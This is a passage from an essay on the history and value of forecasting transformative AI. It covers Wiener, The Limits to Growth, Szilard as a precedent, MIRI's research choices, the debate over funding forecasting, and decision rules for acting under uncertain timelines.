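Some of Sinick's readers thought this was unfair. Wiener was writing about machines that could do anything a person of average ability can, and nobody had built those by 2013. One reader found no date for the prediction in Wiener's writings and pointed out that his campaign amounted to a few letters to two or three union officials. AI still had not had a large effect on employment by 2026, but it is much closer to what Wiener described, so his prediction may turn out to have been merely early.

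This defends his forecast better than it defends his decision to approach the unions, which could have done little in 1950 about machines that were at least 75 years away. Sinick quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who points out that the best response to a distant change may be to do nothing until its big consequences are closer. Even a rough date would have helped Wiener see that he should wait.

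*The Limits to Growth* (1972) sold 12 million copies, according to Sinick's *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) says the book's computer model gave civilisation less than a century. Sinick expected to find a failed prophecy but found a careful claim that society will probably collapse by 2100 if resource use keeps growing exponentially. The book discussed at length whether other materials could replace scarce ones, and he found no significant prediction in it that had turned out wrong.

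That is less impressive than it sounds, because the main claim can't be proved wrong before 2100, and can't be proved wrong at all if growth slows. The book also made no explicit policy recommendations, so a government that accepted all of it would still have had to decide what to do.

MIRI published these findings after examining only a few cases and drew no confident conclusion. Sinick thought it would take many hours of research to learn even whether China's one-child policy had done more good than harm. The most encouraging story on his list involved a broad action, the Ford Foundation's creation of a think tank in India. The economist Lant Pritchett told the charity evaluator GiveWell that the think tank seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, but that people it had influenced then steered the country through the crisis of 1991, with benefits in the trillions of dollars. Nobody would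 have needed to foresee the crisis, but Sinick found no way to check whether the story was true.

### Was Leo Szilard prescient?

The physicist Leo Szilard saw the danger of nuclear weapons years before anyone could build one. In 1936 he assigned his patent on the nuclear chain reaction in a way that kept it secret from the Nazis. Sinick didn't think this showed much foresight, because anything that releases a huge amount of concentrated energy can obviously destroy things, and Szilard, as a Jewish refugee from Germany, already had reason to distrust Hitler without a forecast.

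MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a 72-page study in which Katja Grace checked whether Szilard had predicted the danger and reduced it. Five years later, AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) used him as the standard for judging 20 other leads. It looked for people who had tackled a severe, complex problem decades early, before concern was widespread among scientists, and without experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their efforts were working.

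One researcher spent about half an hour on each lead and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. None was a clear example. Szilard's weighted average was 7.24, just ahead of early warnings about antibiotic resistance (7.11) and a project to protect encryption from quantum computers (6.80). The ratings were very rough, and more than half the leads could have scored higher than Szilard if their most favourable estimates were used.

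AI Impacts and Sinick disagree about Szilard largely because they were measuring different things. Sinick asked whether the prediction was difficult, while AI Impacts' score gives complexity a weight of 5 out of 44, compared with 20 for the number of years in advance and 10 for the lack of feedback. Even if Szilard's mark for complexity fell from ten to zero, his average would drop by only 1.1 points, to about 6.1, which is still higher than the score for AI Impacts' other comparison, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering.

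The possible precedents differed most from work on AI risk in how much feedback people had. People preparing for a disaster like Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss planned their mountain defences by watching other countries' wars. AI Impacts offers two explanations. Feedback may be more common than people expect, in which case those working on AI will get some too, or AI may be a rare exception. The first explanation has become more plausible for the AI of the next few years, because researchers can now test real systems for dangerous abilities, which MIRI could not do in 2013. It remains doubtful for systems far more capable than any tested so far.

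Szilard's later actions show that a correct warning can have unwelcome results. Fearing a German bomb, he persuaded Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, according to Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons*. Szilard came to oppose the use of the weapons the project produced. A report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, reviewed in the forum post *Linkpost*, describes how he and other scientists then failed to influence the decision to bomb Japan or the spread of the weapons after the war.

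Something similar may have happened with AI. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, quotes a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credits Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up AGI. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Sempere notes that Altman may have meant this to sting. Other people would surely have built AI eventually, but Yudkowsky had been trying to warn people, and some of them apparently heard mainly that AGI was possible.

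### Is more forecasting worth buying?

Muehlhauser guessed in 2014 that ten PhD theses might yield one 2:1 update. Someone who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9:1, which means doubling the odds about 3.2 times, with every update pointing the same way. At Muehlhauser's rate that would take 32 theses, or nearly 130 years of work if each takes four years.

MIRI therefore looked for ways to learn that took less staff time. An interview with an expert took a few hours, while an in-depth analysis took 10 to 60 hours. For 2014, Muehlhauser planned more interviews, clearer accounts of existing research, and descriptions of open questions that graduate students could take up.

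MIRI had already decided to spend most of its 2013 research budget on mathematics. It found good strategic research hard to buy, believed it had an advantage in the mathematics of "Friendly AI" (self-improving AI that keeps humane values), and expected academics to take more interest in mathematical work. Mathematicians can enjoy a clearly stated problem without accepting the several disputed assumptions about AI that a reader might need to accept to care about a strategy paper. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

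MIRI concentrated on mathematics, but its choice of problems still depended on a forecast of what advanced AI would be like. Sempere points out that MIRI, like most observers, did not foresee large language models and so did not direct its work towards making them safe.

The high stakes are one argument for acting even when it is very expensive. In the discussion of Sinick's project, a sceptic said he might reconsider if he were highly confident that MIRI could cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%. Another commenter replied that people act on far less. Tracking asteroids cost about $100 million and removed perhaps a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and at that rate a nine-point reduction would be worth $9 trillion. The comparison shows that a very small reduction in risk can justify a project. But asteroid trackers knew that finding a dangerous asteroid would help, whereas the sceptic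 mainly doubted that anything he did would move the risk from AI in a known direction.

Money is better spent on collecting trend data than on most forecasts. Later data moved the median date in Davidson's version of *Biological Anchors* from 2043 to 2030, a shift that could change a funder's mind about projects that take fifteen years to produce results. Sempere recommended in 2023 that somebody collect such data systematically, and credited Epoch AI with good work on it. Forecasters who otherwise disagree can also use the same data.

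His list of obstacles applies mainly to tournaments and prediction sites:

- **Forecasters get rewarded for ignoring rare events.** If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, the chance of none in ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Over most decades, somebody who always says 0% will therefore score better than somebody who correctly says 2%.
- **Important terms have no agreed meaning.** Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI".
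- **Some answers come too late.** Nobody can collect a prize for predicting human extinction, and a prize is worth little to somebody who correctly predicts unimaginable wealth for all.
- **Warnings can prevent what they predict.** If people respond to a high estimate of some risk by reducing it, the estimate looks wrong.
- **The questions are rarely about decisions.** One tournament asked how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030. A funder would learn more from a forecast of whether a particular safety research programme will succeed.

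Sempere still thought forecasting did reasonably well compared with books, think-tank reports and trusting famous intellectuals. He considered giving more weight to the long-range forecasts of people who do well on short-range questions, which he called a "Faustian bargain". The first results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have made this option less attractive, because participants' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-range expectations. He also suggested building a better kind of forecasting around specific decisions.

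Funders have since spent more on forecasting, with disputed results. Open Philanthropy had made forecasting grants since 2015 and gave the subject its own programme in 2024, but closed the fund about two years later. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top Manifold forecaster, puts spending by effective altruists at nearly $100 million. Other causes have got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages or saved about 200,000 lives from malaria, but the piece finds no comparable case of a forecast leading to a demonstrably better decision. It also argues that funders who back long shots should drop the ones that don't succeed.

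The Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice, agreed in the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that too much money had gone to platforms and research, and it thinks funders neglected applied work, such as its own for AI companies and a British minister's team. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute concedes in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop* that the impact so far is "far from the dream". The institute has found that conditional forecasts, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted hacking, are often the most useful to decision-makers. This partly answers Sempere's complaint about questions that nobody needs to decide.

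The best-documented effect on a funder is still the call for new AI tests that forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament helped to inspire. The tournament also showed that progress on existing tests wouldn't settle participants' disagreements about AI's impact, which was a reason to seek different tests as well as harder ones. The forecasts helped change a research plan, but they looked a few years ahead, not decades, and the funder had other reasons too.

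Forecasts can also influence decisions without improving them. The institute says it has informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards, and one commenter replied that forecasters who badly underestimate the danger could make those policies worse. A funder could test with little effort whether forecasts help its own decisions by writing down what it intends to do before it sees a forecast, recording how often it changes its mind, and later checking whether the changes were improvements.

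The case for continuing to forecast depends partly on the next few years. Some forecasters expect AI to transform the economy by 2030 and others expect little change, so it should become clear whose judgement to trust. The institute's head expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. If the trend in the institute's own test as of spring 2026 continued, AI forecasters would match the best humans about a year later. Cheaper forecasts would help most with questions that resolve quickly, because forecasts about 2050 still couldn't be checked until then.

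### Acting without knowing the date

MIRI now advises people not to wait for a reliable date. Its *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* says superhuman AI could plausibly arrive in two or five years and that it would be surprising if it took more than twenty. MIRI has no formal method for calculating a year. It expects the timing to stay unclear until such AI is imminent or already exists, so governments that want to prevent it will have to act before then. Forecasts in 2026 fit this expectation. The AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while LEAP's survey gave a median of 2050 for a somewhat different milestone.

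Whether to act early then depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a halt to AI development would work, that it would do harm *C*, and that failing to halt in time would do harm *L*. If *p* is the probability that waiting would be too late, halting now is better when *pL* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Someone who thinks *L* is fifty times *C* should act at any probability above 2%, so forecasts of 20% and 60% lead to the same decision. If they thought *L* was only twice *C*, the threshold would be 50%, and the choice between those forecasts would decide whether to halt. People who agree on a timeline can therefore still disagree about a halt.

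A funder without such a clear-cut option can look for a plan that does reasonably well whenever AI arrives. In this example, which uses invented payoffs, "regret" is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the date AI arrives.

| Plan | AI in 2030 | AI in 2040 | AI in 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent research only | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Training new researchers only | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
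| Some of each, reviewed every two years | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Whichever date proves correct, the mixed plan is close to the best option, though never the best itself. If the funder treats 2040 and 2050 as equally likely, the mixed plan has the highest expected value whenever the probability of 2030 is between 23% and 56%, so research that moved the funder's estimate from 30% to 50% would not change which plan it should choose.

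The mixed plan does well at the later dates because the funder can move money as evidence comes in. To be able to do this, the funder has to avoid committing all its money for decades and keep both programmes running at a size from which they can grow. The drawback is that in any given year one of them will look like the wrong priority.

The reviews work better if people agree beforehand what would change the plan. Otherwise each new result leads to an argument about whether it matters, and those who would lose money or influence have a reason to say it doesn't. AI companies use this idea in their policies on adding safeguards as their systems gain dangerous abilities, though one commenter on the funding debate thinks companies ignore those policies when profits are at stake.

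A warning sign is useful only if it comes early enough. Suppose a government decides to act when AI systems can complete tasks of a certain length, and needs its new rules in force before they can complete tasks eight times as long, which is three doublings. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, this would take 21 months, but at the more recent rate of one every four months, it would take 12. Rules that take 18 months to write would be ready in time in the first case and six months late in the second. The government therefore needs a good forecast for the next two years, but not one for 2050.

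People can also choose the wrong sign. In 1976, I. J. Good treated grandmaster chess as the sign to watch for. Anyone who followed him would have raised the alarm in 1997, although the winning program could only play chess. Sempere recommends using several overlapping measures for a vague idea such as human-level AI, which makes this mistake less likely. MIRI doubts that even a good set of signs would give much notice, because AI may improve abruptly once it can do most AI research itself. If so, any response that takes years has to begin before the signs appear.
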